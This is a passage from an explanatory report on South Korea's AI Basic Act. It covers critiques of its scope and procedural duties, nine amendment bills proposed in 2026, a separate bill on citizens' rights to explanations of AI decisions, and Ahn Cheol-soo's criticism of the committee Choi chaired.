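The Act's term "high-impact" resembles one in Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025 and that strongly influenced the Korean law, according to Park (2026) in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Lee Hae-min had meant the term to cover more than a system's users, but Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that the ministry's rules shifted the Act from protecting affected people to protecting "users", a category that includes businesses using someone else's AI.

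If a hospital buys a system that helps diagnose patients, the hospital is the user and the patient is the person affected. Rules that require the developer mainly to protect the hospital favour an organisation with its own experts and considerable control over how its doctors use the system over a patient who has neither. Park accepts that the change reduced the number of companies with duties under the Act, but thinks it put responsibility in the wrong place. The presidential AI committee has since called for amendments to correct such flaws.

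Critics on opposite sides of the debate both say the Act's duties focus too much on procedure. Kim and Omar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that favours light regulation, praised the Act's support for data, AI clusters and skilled staff. But they expected its labels, computing threshold and reporting duties to produce more paperwork than accountability. Civil-society critics want stricter rules, but they also object that the Act's requirements mostly concern a company's procedures and have little to do with whether the resulting system is safe. This agreement is some evidence that the duties are badly designed, but it does not settle whether lawmakers should remove them or replace them with tougher ones.

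### The amendments proposed in 2026

Lawmakers have tried both. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026 they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Choi was not among the sponsors named. The main proposals were these:

| Lead sponsor | Party | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Democratic Party | Companies must define in advance what an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, is allowed to do |
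| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic Party | The Act would state that developers may train AI on data that is not personal |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic Party | Simple editing with AI, such as colour correction, would need no label |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic Party | Public bodies must carry out a security review before using AI |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power Party | Developers would mark AI output in machine-readable form, and services built on AI would add a label that people can recognise |
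| Kim Sung-won | People Power Party | The state could designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive Party | AI that strongly influences job placement, work assignments or personnel decisions would count as high-impact |

As in 2024, a lawmaker's party does not reliably predict what they propose. Kim Sung-won, whose party had put promoting AI first, wants the state to supervise dangerous models directly, whereas the Act mostly leaves their developers to assess the risks. Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, wants to relax the labelling rules. Ahn's proposal gives separate duties to developers and the companies that use their models, which addresses a problem like the one Park described.

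On 3 September 2026, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues proposed a separate law that would let citizens demand an explanation or review of an AI decision that affects them, ZDNet Korea reported in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (2026). Civic groups had raised the lack of such rights in 2024. In its November 2026 framework, the government prefers amending existing laws to passing new ones, so Cha might win support more easily by adding these rights to the AI Basic Act.

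Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential AI committee, said the framework should make the law predictable for companies and let citizens feel safe (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*). Yoo had promised companies much the same when the Act passed almost two years earlier.

### Ahn Cheol-soo's criticism of the committee

Ahn, one of the sponsors of the original 19 bills, made the most direct criticism of the committee Choi had led. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026), published about six months after the Act took effect, he said that disputes over broadcasting had delayed the legislation. He argued that South Korea could have passed the world's first such law, ahead of the European Union, if the committee had moved a bit faster. He wanted separate committees for science and broadcasting.

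The dates do not support blaming Choi for South Korea losing the race to the EU. The EU adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024, the same month the Assembly elected her committee chair. Any delay that kept South Korea from being first happened in the previous Assembly, when she was not a member. Under Choi, the committee went from its first hearing to a unanimous vote in only two months. Ahn's complaint applies better to the committee's attention during her period as chair, because broadcasting was crowding out preparation for the AI bill in November 2024.

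Choi is not known to have replied. But her ministry bill of April 2025 rested on much the same premise as Ahn's proposal, that broadcasting and AI should be handled separately. She applied it to the government but not to the Assembly's own committee, so the same lawmakers would still have dealt with both subjects.

Ahn also wants the Assembly to revise the Act at least once a year so that it does not hold back innovation. Lawmakers are already close to that pace, with one amendment passed before the Act took effect and nine more proposed in the summer of 2026. Annual revision would help remove rules that turn out badly. But companies would find it harder to know which rules will apply when a product is ready, and uncertainty was already one of their main complaints.

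Song Ki-heon, also a Democrat, had replaced Choi as chair by 8 September 2026, but the disputes continued. That day the committee questioned the government about AI's effect on jobs, but it had spent the morning on a partisan resolution about one of its own members and did not resume until about 3 p.m., according to 서 (2026), in *과방위, 플랫폼·티빙·AI 현안 점검*.
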